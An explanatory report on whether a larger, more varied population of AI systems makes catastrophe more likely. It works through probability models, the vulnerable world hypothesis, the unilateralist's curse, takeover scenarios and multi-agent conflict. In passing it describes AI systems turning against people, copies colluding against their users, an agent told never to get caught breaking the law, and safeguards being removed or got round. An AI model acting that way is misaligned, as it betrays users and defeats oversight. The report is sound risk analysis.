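# Whether a More Varied Population of AI Systems Makes Harmful Events More Likely

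## What is being claimed, and what counts as diversity among AI systems?

Companies now run enormous numbers of AI systems, and many of these systems write and run software, answer customers and deal with one another with little supervision. The AI population is all the AI systems acting in the world, or in one setting, at a given time. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep such systems from doing serious harm, disagree about whether a population becomes more or less dangerous as its members become less alike.

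One view is that a large population of AI systems that differ as much as people do will include some with unusual aims or ways of reasoning, and a few of those will lead to serious harm. On this view, the more systems there are and the more they vary, the more likely it is that at least one causes a disaster.

The rival view is that a varied population is less likely to fail all at once than a population of near-copies. Different systems make different mistakes at different times, and one can catch what another misses.

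Suppose every resident of a block of flats has a key to the street door. If the residents are a varied group, it is more likely that one of them will lend the key to a burglar. If they are all alike, say office workers who are out from eight to six, nobody is there during the day to notice a burglar picking the lock. More variety among the residents can therefore raise the first risk and lower the second in the same building.

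The claim that variety is dangerous has no standard statement. Its parts come from several literatures, some of which are mainly about people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if do-it-yourself biology let anyone with a little training kill millions. Because there are so many people and their motives vary so widely, a few would use the technique even at great cost to themselves. Replacing the people with AI systems gives most of the claim about AI. The premise about motives would need separate support, however, because AI systems' motives need not vary in the way people's do.

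*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, and both sides of the dispute could cite it. It lists conflict between agents with different goals as well as "homogeneity and correlated failures". Correlated failures occur together more often than they would if the systems failed independently.

The opposing view is easier to find set out in a single source. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a proposal for "agentic neurodivergence", an ecosystem of AI systems with different goals and values. In the proposed ecosystem, no system is dominant, and the systems compete, cooperate and restrain one another's extremes.

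The expression "human-level cognitive diversity" causes much confusion because it can mean two things. It can mean that AI systems have reached roughly human ability and also differ from one another, or that they differ from one another as widely as people do, whatever their ability. A thousand copies of one very capable system would have the ability but almost no diversity, while many weak chatbots with different opinions would be diverse but unable to do much damage. Both Bostrom's argument and the version about AI require odd motives and a technology that enables whoever has them to commit mass killing.

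An AI population might be much less varied than humanity in some ways and much more varied in others. Humans share a body plan and an evolutionary history, and most grew up among other humans. Edge's *Another Kind Of Diversity*, an essay that welcomes variety, distinguishes "Close AIs", which think more or less as people do, from "Far AIs", which think in ways people cannot understand.

### More kinds of harm, and more harm

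It is a mistake to phrase the claim as diversity enlarging the "probability space" of harmful events, and this phrasing makes the claim look easier to prove than it is.

In the standard theory, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, a probability space has three parts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains. There is a set of outcomes, Ω. There is a family of events, each of which is a set of outcomes. And there is a measure, P, which gives every event a number under these rules:

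- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A;
- P(Ω) = 1;
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) when A and B have no outcome in common.

For one throw of a six-sided die, the set of outcomes Ω is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and "even" is the event {2, 4, 6}, which has probability 3/6 if the die is fair. The set of outcomes can grow, and the family of events with it, but the total probability is always 1. Replacing a fair six-sided die that has one losing face with a fair twenty-sided die that has three increases the number of ways to lose, but lowers the chance of losing from about 0.17 to 0.15.

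The same thing can happen with AI systems. The table gives invented probabilities for the first serious harm that an AI population causes in a year. Only the first harm counts, so the rows are mutually exclusive.

| First serious harm of the year | Near-copies | Varied population, case A | Varied population, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Attack on a power grid | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
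| Market crash | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Release of a pathogen | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| **Any serious harm** | **0.10** | **0.10** | **0.16** |

Both varied populations have three kinds of harm, while the near-copies have one. In case A, the new kinds gain 0.06 and the old kind loses 0.06, so the total probability of harm stays the same. In case B, the new kinds gain 0.08 and the old kind loses only 0.02, so the total rises by 0.06. The claim requires the new kinds of harm to gain more probability than the old kinds lose, with the difference coming from the "None" row.

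Whether a more varied population of AI systems makes harmful events more likely depends on the systems and how people deploy them. If unusual systems join a population of near-copies that otherwise carries on as before, the old dangers probably remain and the newcomers add their own, unless they also restrain the existing systems. If the unusual systems instead take over work that the near-copies used to do, they remove some of the old danger, and the total could rise or fall.

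The longer list may feel worse partly because people tend to count outcomes. The classical interpretation of probability gives every possible outcome an equal share, so the probability of an event is the fraction of outcomes in which it occurs. This works for fair dice but badly for lists that somebody has drawn up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample: a coin can also land on its edge, but nobody concludes that heads has a probability of one third. If we apply equal shares to the table, the near-copies have a 1 in 2 chance of serious harm and the varied populations have a 3 in 4 chance, purely because of how many rows there are.

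The number of rows is also partly up to whoever writes them. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that one could split the harm from disinformation into harm from disinformation spread on Monday, harm from disinformation spread on Tuesday, and so on. The split adds kinds of harm without adding any harm. (Bales does think that several AI harms together could be much worse than their sum, but the argument for that rests on how the harms interact, and the count does no work in it.)

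Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), found that people judge an event more probable when its description lists the particular ways it could happen, and less probable when the description lists the alternatives instead. Both effects favour a higher estimate of disaster when a writer lists the possible disasters separately but groups the harmless outcomes together. The higher estimate isn't necessarily an error. Tversky and Koehler note that the details can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. A path to disaster that nobody had thought of is worth knowing about, but its probability still has to be estimated.

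### More systems, more varied systems, worse systems

People who argue about AI diversity tend to conflate three changes: more systems, more variation among them, and a worse average disposition. A disposition is a system's standing tendency to act in a certain way. If we measure it crudely, as the chance that a system causes a given harm in a year, we can change one of the three at a time.

If 100 identical systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm in a given year, the expected number of harms that year is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

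- Change only the number, to 1,000 systems of the same kind, and the expected number of harms rises to 1.
- Change only the variety: keep 100 systems, but let 99 of them have no chance of causing the harm and the last one a chance of 1 in 10. The average is still 1 in 1,000, and the expected number of harms is still 0.1.
- Change only the average disposition, to 1 in 100 for each of 100 identical systems, and the expected number is 1 again.

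So variety by itself did not change the expected number of disasters. This doesn't refute the claim, which is about the chance of at least one disaster, and the calculation also leaves out any effects the systems have on one another. But an argument that begins "with more, and more varied, AI systems" may rest entirely on the number of systems rather than their variety.

The three changes often happen together. When a company releases an open-weight model, which anybody can download, run and alter, the number of systems grows, and so does their variety as people adapt the model to their own purposes. Some people will remove its safeguards, which makes the average system less safe. If harm then rises, any of the three changes could be the cause, so the rise alone does not show that variety caused it.

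Increasing the number of AIs, with nothing else changed, can make catastrophe more or less likely, depending on how well they cooperate and how their capability relates to their disposition. *“Redundant” AI alignment* presents a toy model that varies only the number of AIs. Each AI has a random level of capability and some chance of going astray, and catastrophe follows when the others are too weak to stop one that does. If the others can pool their strength perfectly, extra AIs almost always help. For example, if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the strongest of three AIs outweighs the other two combined half the time, while the strongest of five outweighs the other four combined only once in 24 times. In the version without pooling, extra AIs do harm if more capable ones are more prone to go astray, because the strongest AI in a larger population tends to be more capable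 and is the one that the others may be unable to stop.

### Copies, models and families

AI systems are harder to count than people because one model can run as many copies. A model is one set of trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. A copy is one running instance of a model. Copying a model costs much less than training one, so, as Hammond and colleagues observe, a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of copies. These copies all have the same weights, so they share any tendencies that come from those weights.

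A million copies are thus closer to one employee who answers a million phone calls than to a million employees. The comparison is imperfect because copies receive different instructions, use different tools, and usually have some randomness in their output, so two copies can behave quite differently. But they all have the same weights, so they share any flaw in those weights.

Different models can also be closely related. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an old one, which means training it further on a smaller body of material. Even developers who start from scratch may use much the same data and methods as their competitors. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that systems which nominally run on different models can still amount to a monoculture, a population in which most systems are the same model or close relatives of it. A bank might use one AI agent to approve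 loans, another to review the approvals and a third to audit the reviews, each under a different brand name. If all three were fine-tuned from the same model, the second and third may just repeat the first one's judgment.

A census of AI systems could find, for example, a million copies, twelve models and four families. The number of copies is the relevant count for someone worried about the volume of automated fraud. Someone worried about a blind spot that no reviewer will catch should use the number of families, or a smaller number if the families learned from the same data.

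### Alike in what respect?

Many arguments about AI diversity go wrong by overlooking that systems can be alike in one respect and different in another. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to resemble one another closely, because running more copies of a model costs far less than training a new one and latecomers will imitate whatever worked. If so, the systems will share their algorithms, but they won't necessarily share their alignment, that is, how well their aims match what people want from them. Developers fine-tune systems for very different tasks, and if fine-tuning shapes a system's aims, a population with uniform algorithms can still vary widely in alignment. One reply is that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system only points it at a task and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. This has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may differ between kinds of fine-tuning.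 A claim that AI systems are alike or diverse therefore needs to specify whether it is about their training methods, data, goals, errors or conduct.

AI systems can be alike in one respect and different in another. Two copies of one model can have identical weights but opposed goals, as when one bargains for a buyer and the other for a seller. Two models from rival companies may have different instructions and still make the same mistake about an obscure fact because both learned it from the same web page. Two models can also behave identically for months, each refusing to help with a weapon, although one refuses because of its training and the other because of a filter that clever wording will get past.

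People who favour diversity among AI systems want different kinds of it. The Edge essay calls for AIs with strange concepts, some of them left to develop on the surface of the moon or at the bottom of ocean trenches, but with "appropriate safeguards on their disposition towards humans". It favours variety in how AIs think while limiting variety in their disposition. The researchers described by King's College London propose agentic neurodivergence, in which systems have different goals and values. Someone who fears a varied population could accept the essay's proposal fairly easily if the safeguards hold, but would find agentic neurodivergence harder to accept because different goals are what they fear.

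## Why would more, and more varied, AI systems make one disastrous actor more likely?

Bostrom's example of do-it-yourself biology is part of a broader argument about people, the vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless governments get far better at preventing it. Bostrom regards its truth as an open question. His main illustration is "easy nukes". Suppose physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Each person has a small chance of wanting to destroy a city, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, and among billions of people that is enough for hundreds to do it.

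The hypothesis assumes a world in which states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can solve global problems, and people have "diverse motivations". Most people want ordinary things like money, status and comfort. Bostrom calls the few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual".

For AI systems, the argument would run as follows. The brackets show which parts have a source and which are a reconstruction.

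1. Some harms are so large, and so easy to cause, that a single actor could bring about a disaster. (Bostrom, writing about people.)
2. Many AI systems will have the means to cause such a harm. (Reconstruction. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models a world in which many actors could each end civilisation. He would count machine intelligences among them if they had the means, but he doesn't claim that they do.)
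3. Each of these systems has some chance, however small, of causing the harm in a given year. (Bostrom for people. For AI, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) comes close. It describes a permanently safe world as "highly improbable", because even well-aligned systems would have to work without malfunction for as long as they were in service.)
4. The systems act independently of one another. (Sotos assumes this about his actors. For AI it is a reconstruction.)
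5. The more the systems vary, the more of them have extreme dispositions. (Reconstruction.)
6. Nobody reliably stops an attempt. (Bostrom, from the weakness of policing.)
7. Therefore, the larger and more varied the AI population, the more likely it is that at least one system causes a disaster.

### From people to AI systems

Bostrom specifies a "recognizably human" range of motives, which AI systems may not have. Nielsen (2023) warns in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that "diverse motivations" may have no clear meaning for beings very unlike humans.

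A better reason to expect dangerous outliers among AI systems is that people build and alter them. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorts the ways a system can become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause, which can be somebody's intention, a mistake, the environment, or changes the system makes to itself. For example, a designer could build a system to kill, a hacker could reverse one sign in the objective of a system for curing cancer so that it maximises the number of cases, or a cosmic ray could flip a critical bit. Yampolskiy considers deliberate malevolence the hardest of these to defend against. If members of the human apocalyptic residual can build or alter AI systems, they can pass on their motives, and variety among people will then give the AI population a residual of its own, however uniform its other members are.

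*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too, provided they have good social motives. How to write code that produces such motives is an unsolved problem. But Yampolskiy thinks a copy of an unvetted person's brain, running on a computer, would probably have the usual human greed and envy and much more power to act on them.

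Both could be right, because a human-like population includes a residual of people whom no punishment would deter, as well as average people. Bostrom finds it plausible that this residual is more than one person in a million. If the rate is one in a million, and a million AI systems varied exactly as people do, the chance that at least one of them belonged to the residual would be 63%.

Alien motives aren't necessarily more dangerous than human-like ones. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AI systems with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Alien motives become a serious problem in systems that pursue long-term goals extremely hard, but the essay treats slightly flawed human-like motives as a problem in those systems too. The risk therefore depends on how many systems are disposed to cause the harm,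 and resemblance to humans is a poor guide to that number.

### More systems

Let p be the chance that one system causes a given harm in a year. The chance that it does not is 1 − p. If N systems act independently, the chance that none of them causes the harm is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does, the any-failure probability, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

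With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this comes to about 0.63. The table shows what happens when developers manage to halve p.

| Number of systems | Any-failure probability, p = 0.001 | Any-failure probability, p = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |

In a small population, making each system twice as safe halves the risk. Among 10,000 systems it makes almost no difference.

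N must count independent chances, so a million copies of one model add far less than a million to it. Counting every running copy therefore makes the argument from numbers look stronger than it is, though the argument does get stronger as people adapt models in separate ways.

N should also exclude systems that lack the means to cause the harm. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, distinguishes an intelligence from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories or words. He observes that Stalin's brain could not have killed a million Soviet citizens from Switzerland. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems could carry out the harm, the probability of at least one failure falls from 0.63 to 0.01.

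The best reply is that the means will spread. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) lists reasons why owners might give an AI system free use of their resources, among them competition, ideology and confidence that it is safe. It also points out that skill in one "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people, might be enough to make a system dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that people may act on a system's output, so a system without tools can still have influence. These arguments show that N could become large, but not that it is large for any particular harm. Limiting access still lowers N, even when nobody knows what a system is disposed to do.

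A larger population contains more defenders as well as more attackers, but the formula includes only the attackers. The added defenders offset the added attackers only if they help stop a larger share of attempts. If defenders stop 90% of attempts, the chance that a given system succeeds falls to a tenth of p, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 systems succeeds falls from 0.63 to 0.095. If the population then grows to 10,000 and defenders still stop 90%, the probability returns to 0.63. To keep it at 0.095, they would have to stop 99%.

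Sotos (2017) gives reasons to doubt that defenders could keep up with engineered diseases. Each new attack may need its own defence. Before the disease takes hold, defenders have to detect the outbreak, identify the agent, develop a remedy and perhaps make billions of doses, and the authorities have to act. Defenders have better prospects against harms that develop slowly or can be undone, so the any-failure argument is much less convincing for a wave of fraud than for a pathogen.

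The value of p can change too. Bostrom considers changing the distribution of human motives but expects little from it. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be. Devastation might require one willing user, hundreds, or many thousands, and halving the residual prevents it only if the number required lies between the residual's new and old sizes. If that number could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, a factor of two covers only 5% to 10% of the range. Bostrom is more hopeful about a technology's early years, when perhaps only the staff of certain laboratories can use it and employers can screen them.

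Ćirković replies in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that experience turns people into members of the residual, so its membership is not fixed. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of these members, and that limiting totalitarian movements would therefore shrink the residual.

The same reply is stronger for AI, because a developer can retrain a model and change the disposition of all its copies, which nobody can do with people. But to keep the probability of any failure at 1%, p must be about 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 independent systems and about 1 in 100 million for a million systems. Confirming the second figure by direct testing would take hundreds of millions of trials. In a varied population, developers would also have to repeat the testing and retraining for each model.

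The value of p can also rise. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that the propensities of AI systems are likely to differ between systems and can change while a system is in use. Increasing N can also raise p. Sotala describes a scenario in which many AI systems turn against people despite poor odds of success, because each reasons that a more capable rival may move first.

### More varied systems

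So far every system has had the same p. When the chances differ, the any-failure probability is one minus the product of all the separate chances of no harm:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

If ten systems each have a 0.1 chance of failing, independently of one another, the probability that at least one fails is 0.65. If nine of them instead have a 0.01 chance and the tenth has a 0.91 chance, that probability rises to 0.92, even though the average chance is still 0.1 and the expected number of failures is still one.

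The extra risk arises because failures coincide less often when the systems are unequal. The chance that two or more fail in the same year is 26% for the ten equal systems and 8% for the unequal ones. A second failure adds to the expected number of failures but not to the chance of having at least one. For any fixed average chance of failure, the probability that no system fails is the product of each system's chance of not failing. That product is largest when the chances are all equal, so any inequality makes at least one failure more likely.

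This is the neatest mathematical argument for the claim, but the effect nearly vanishes when all the chances are small. If half of 1,000 systems have a chance of 0.0001 and the other half have a chance of 0.0019, the probability of at least one failure is 0.6325, compared with 0.6323 when all have 0.001. Sotos shows that, as long as no actor's chance exceeds about 0.1 a year, an unequal population behaves like an equal one of a different size, so an actor with three times the usual chance counts as three actors.

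Adding one actor matters much more if that actor has a large chance of causing disaster. In one of Sotos's examples, 3,000 biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, which gives civilisation a median lifetime of 231 years. Adding one more such actor, human or machine, shortens this by 28 days. He also considers a murderous superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation. By his formula, adding it would cut the median to about 13 years. Sotos still thinks the many people who might acquire the same power are the more urgent problem.

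The mathematical result also depends on holding the population's actual average fixed. Sotos writes that any spread around the mean chance makes survival less likely, but that isn't true when each system gets its disposition independently. The spread is widest when every system is either certain to cause the harm or harmless. If each of ten systems has a 1 in 10 chance of being the dangerous kind, the chance that all ten are harmless is 0.9^10. The chance that at least one causes the harm is therefore 0.65, the same as for ten identical systems that each have a 0.1 chance of causing it. Some populations contain several dangerous systems and others contain none, and the two effects cancel. Developers who release new systems of uncertain disposition are probably closer to this case than to one with a fixed average.

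Variety has a stronger effect if it changes the average p itself. Suppose dangerousness follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0, and a system causes the harm if it scores above 4. With a standard deviation of 1, about 3 systems in 100,000 exceed the threshold. With a standard deviation of 1.5, nearly 4 in 1,000 do, which is about 120 times as many. In a population of 1,000, the chance of at least one such system rises from 3% to 98%, even though the average system is no more dangerous.

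The earlier examples held the average chance of harm constant, but this one holds only the average trait constant, and the average chance of harm rises 120-fold. If AI dispositions are spread around a safe average, with disaster far out in the tail, variety should matter a great deal.

Researchers already apply this kind of calculation to single models, counting queries instead of systems. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) derives the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds a danger threshold. It raises the chance that a single query stays below the threshold to the power n, then subtracts the result from one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each query was to produce a given harmful behaviour, such as useful instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Much of the risk came from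 the few queries with the highest probabilities, and those probabilities grew predictably as the number of queries increased. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

So rare, extreme cases do dominate the risk in real AI systems, and developers can partly predict them before release. But this is variation among questions put to one model, which isn't evidence that a more varied set of models has a longer tail.

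The 120-fold figure also depends on where the threshold is. If the typical system is already dangerous, more variety means fewer dangerous systems. For example, with a threshold one unit below the average, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 reduces the share of systems above the threshold from 84% to 75%. The figure also assumes a normal curve. If testing kept every system above some score out of use, the curve would have no tail beyond that score, however much the remaining systems varied.

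### Systems that mean well

An actor can cause a disaster without a bad motive. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia, expecting them to provide some hunting and do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a problem that arises when any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone.

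In their model, each actor wants what is best for all and estimates the value of the step. The estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so nobody should act, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then goes ahead by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four independent actors and 82% with ten. The formula is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is now the chance of an honest mistake.

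A large group's average estimate tends to be close to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to be too high, and increasingly so as the group grows. When any member can act alone, the most optimistic member's estimate determines whether anyone acts.

Here variety in reasoning adds risk even if all the systems have the same good aims. If the standard deviation of their errors rises from 1 to 1.5, the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead by mistake rises from about 50% to 69%. With a standard deviation of 1, four copies that always made the same error would have only a 16% chance, because either all of them would go ahead or none would.

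The curse also applies when a project needs everyone's consent, because a single mistaken refusal can block it. An agreement among developers to withhold a dangerous system, for example, could fail because one of them misjudged the danger.

Actors who understand the problem can largely avoid it. An actor who is tempted to go ahead should ask why nobody else has, and act only if the step would still look worthwhile assuming everyone else thought it a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires in a simple case where good and bad steps are equally common. With two actors, each should act only if it estimates the step's value at above 0.54, instead of above zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* goes further, arguing that it is a misconception to treat the curse as a flaw that affects agents as such.

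Developers might be able to train AI systems to reason in this way. But the calculation assumes that each actor knows how many others face the same choice and that the others follow the same rule. Systems from one developer could probably meet these conditions, but this would be harder for systems that different people had trained for different purposes.

### Several routes to disaster

Varied systems might also be dangerous in different ways, so that a defence against one would not stop the others. Sotala calls such risks disjunctive, meaning that A or B or C could happen and any one of them could be enough to cause a disaster. This is partly his answer to critics who say that stories of AI takeover are too detailed to be likely. There may be a considerable chance that one of these stories comes true even if each is improbable.

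The combined chance of several routes depends on how much they overlap. If four routes each have a 5% chance, the total is 20% if no two can happen together, about 19% if they are independent, and only 5% if all four happen in exactly the same circumstances. Sienicki and Sienicki examine four pathways to catastrophe: AI systems whose objectives diverge from what people intended, harmful use by people, failures within organisations, and competition that rushes systems into use. They treat these as neither mutually exclusive nor independent because, for example, competition can weaken safeguards and human misuse may involve autonomous systems. They decline to combine the four into a single probability. Their analysis supports the view that there are several routes, but it doesn't justify adding up their chances.

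Each route is also a chain of steps that must all occur. A harmful act must have serious effects, the effects must spread, and attempts to contain them must fail. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls this kind of model conjunctive. A route can be no more likely than its least likely step. If a route had five steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, its total chance would be about 3%. With four such routes, if independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 12%. Blocking any one step blocks the route, so if several routes depend on the same step, such as getting a laboratory to make a pathogen, a single safeguard there can block all of them, however varied the systems that might try.

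## How can interaction among AI systems cause harm that none would cause alone?

Hammond and colleagues recount that in 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon each set the price of a biology textbook based on the other's price, until the book was listed at $24 million. Either program would probably have charged an ordinary price against ordinary competitors.

Suppose one program always charges 25% more than its rival and the other always charges 1% less. Each round then multiplies the price by 1.25 × 0.99, or about 1.24, and a $100 book passes $24 million in round 59. Two copies of the lower-pricing program would slowly reduce the price, while two copies of the higher-pricing program would pass $24 million in round 28. The runaway price therefore depends on how the two rules combine, and a mixture of different programs is neither necessary for it nor the worst case.

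So far, this report has considered the chance that a single system causes harm. A combination of systems can also cause harm that none of them would cause alone, so a developer who tests each system separately can miss the risk.

### Conflict and failed coordination

Hammond and colleagues call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. They call it conflict when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others.

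Differing conventions alone can cause miscoordination. Driving on the left or the right is safe as long as everyone on the road does the same. The researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on American rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Two models trained on the same country's rules would have made a better comparison, because the training may have made the models worse drivers in other ways.

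This problem should shrink as AI systems get better at communicating. If agents share a goal, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow it. This doesn't help when there is no time to communicate, as in traffic.

A more varied population also has more kinds of encounter. With k types of system, there are k(k + 1)/2 possible pairings, including each type with itself, so five types give 15 and 20 types give 210. For groups of three, the figures are 35 and 1,540. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of types grows.

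But most of the 210 pairings may be harmless, and a longer list of pairings doesn't prove a higher risk, just as a longer list of disasters doesn't. The risk depends on how often systems meet and how often a meeting goes wrong. If all types are equally common in a large population, the chance that two randomly chosen systems are of different types is 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of types. That is 80% with five types and 95% with 20, so the first few types account for most of the increase in unlike meetings. If unlike pairs are on average as safe as like pairs, adding types doesn't change the expected number of harmful meetings, though adding systems does if each new system also deals with others.

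Pairs of unlike systems may be worse than pairs of similar ones. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that different owners train separately and that meet only after training. In one of its games, two systems must settle on the same plan or get nothing. The first number in each cell is the first system's payoff.

| | Second system picks plan A | Second system picks plan B |
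|---|---|---|
| First system picks plan A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First system picks plan B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A system trained to maximise the total payoff picks plan A, which yields 5 rather than plan B's 4. A system trained to maximise the smallest payoff picks plan B, where the worse-off party gets 2 instead of 1. If these two systems meet, they pick different plans and both get nothing, although either plan would have been better for both. Neither system is selfish, and each follows a respectable idea of fairness. Two systems with the same idea of fairness would have picked the same plan.

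Stastny and colleagues reduced such failures by training systems that could switch between ideas of fairness depending on how the other side behaved. Some failures remained because a system that accepts whatever standard the other side proposes is easy to exploit, while one that refuses to be exploited will sometimes refuse a reasonable deal. The experiments used small games, so they show how bargaining can fail but not how often it would fail in real negotiations.

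Differences in belief can also prevent a deal. Suppose two AI systems advise rival states about a territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each side 20. If both systems give the first state a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first state and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. Any split that gives the first state between 40 and 80 is then better for both than war. But if each system gives its own side an 80% chance, each expects 60 from war, and no split of 100 gives both sides 60.

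*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists several reasons why intelligent systems may fail to cooperate, including false beliefs, different notions of fairness, incompatible commitments and an inability to make credible promises. It argues that cooperation is a separate skill from other abilities, and cites humanity's record of wars.

Several of these failures can occur between copies of one model. If a model tends to overrate whichever side it works for, two copies advising opposite sides will disagree about who would win. Copies can also have different private information. Suppose a seller's agent values a machine at $40,000 and knows only that the most the buyer's agent will pay is equally likely to be $50,000 or $100,000. Asking for $50,000 guarantees a gain of $10,000, while asking for $100,000 gains $60,000 half the time, or $30,000 on average. So the agent asks for $100,000,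 and half the time it loses a sale that would have benefited both sides. A smarter agent with the same information would ask for the same price, which is why Hammond and colleagues doubt that general progress in AI will remove such failures.

They also describe experiments in which similar agents cooperated badly. In a benchmark called GovSim, groups of agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake, and have to avoid exhausting it. Researchers tested 15 language models, and even the best avoided exhausting it in only 54% of cases. In a military simulation with eight AI-run states, all five models tested escalated in some way, even from neutral starting conditions. Both experiments tested one model at a time, so the failures occurred among copies of the same model. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

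Similarity may help in some cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that knows it is playing against a copy of itself might reason that the copy will choose as it does, and therefore cooperate. (Copies could use the same reasoning to collude against the people they serve.)

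Conflict therefore depends on both the number of systems and their variety. More systems mean more encounters, and differences in conventions, beliefs or ideas of fairness make an encounter more likely to end in conflict. But a population of copies can have many of these differences too, because the copies work for different people and know different things.

Even if nearly all encounters between AI systems are harmless, the rest could matter a great deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk believes that threats by powerful AI agents, or by people using AI, may be among the largest sources of expected future suffering. If so, the average encounter is a poor guide to the risk, just as the average system's disposition is when a few extreme systems cause most of the harm.

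### Selection among variants

A population can become more dangerous even if no system in it changes, because the dangerous systems may spread faster than the others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this is likely to happen with AI. Evolution by natural selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
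- Retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Natural selection doesn't require genes or even life. It can act on AI systems because they differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new systems from old ones, and some systems attract more users than others. Hendrycks expects the systems that win out to be selfish, meaning that they act in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

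For example, one company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent never to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. If it earns higher profits, other companies will copy it or go out of business. Each company may only want to keep up with its rivals, but the population of agents becomes less law-abiding.

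The arithmetic shows how much this depends on variation. Let x be the share of the population that has a harmful trait, and let s be that variant's growth advantage per round of copying. After one round, the share is

x(1 + s) / (1 + sx).

Each round multiplies the ratio of harmful to harmless systems by 1 + s. If the harmful variant starts at 1% of the population, the ratio is 1 to 99, so it must grow 99-fold for the variant to reach half the population. With a 10% advantage (s = 0.1), that takes about 48 rounds.

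| Starting share of the harmful variant | Rounds to reach half, 10% advantage | Rounds to reach half, 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48 | 462 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 145 | 1,388 |
| None | Never | Never |

Making the variant 10,000 times rarer at the start only triples the time it takes, so rarity gives little protection. Complete absence protects completely, but only until somebody alters a system or a new round of training produces the trait.

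Selection also works fastest when the population is most mixed. With the 10% advantage, a variant that makes up 1% of the population gains about 0.1 percentage points in the next round, while one at 50% gains about 2.4. Hendrycks cites a more general result, Fisher's fundamental theorem, which relates the rate of adaptation to the amount of variation. He expects selection pressure on AI systems to be strong if there are "many varied AIs".

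So selection depends on variety. The number of systems doesn't appear in the formula, but it still matters indirectly, because a trait that arises in one system in a million will probably be missing from a population of a hundred and present in a population of several million.

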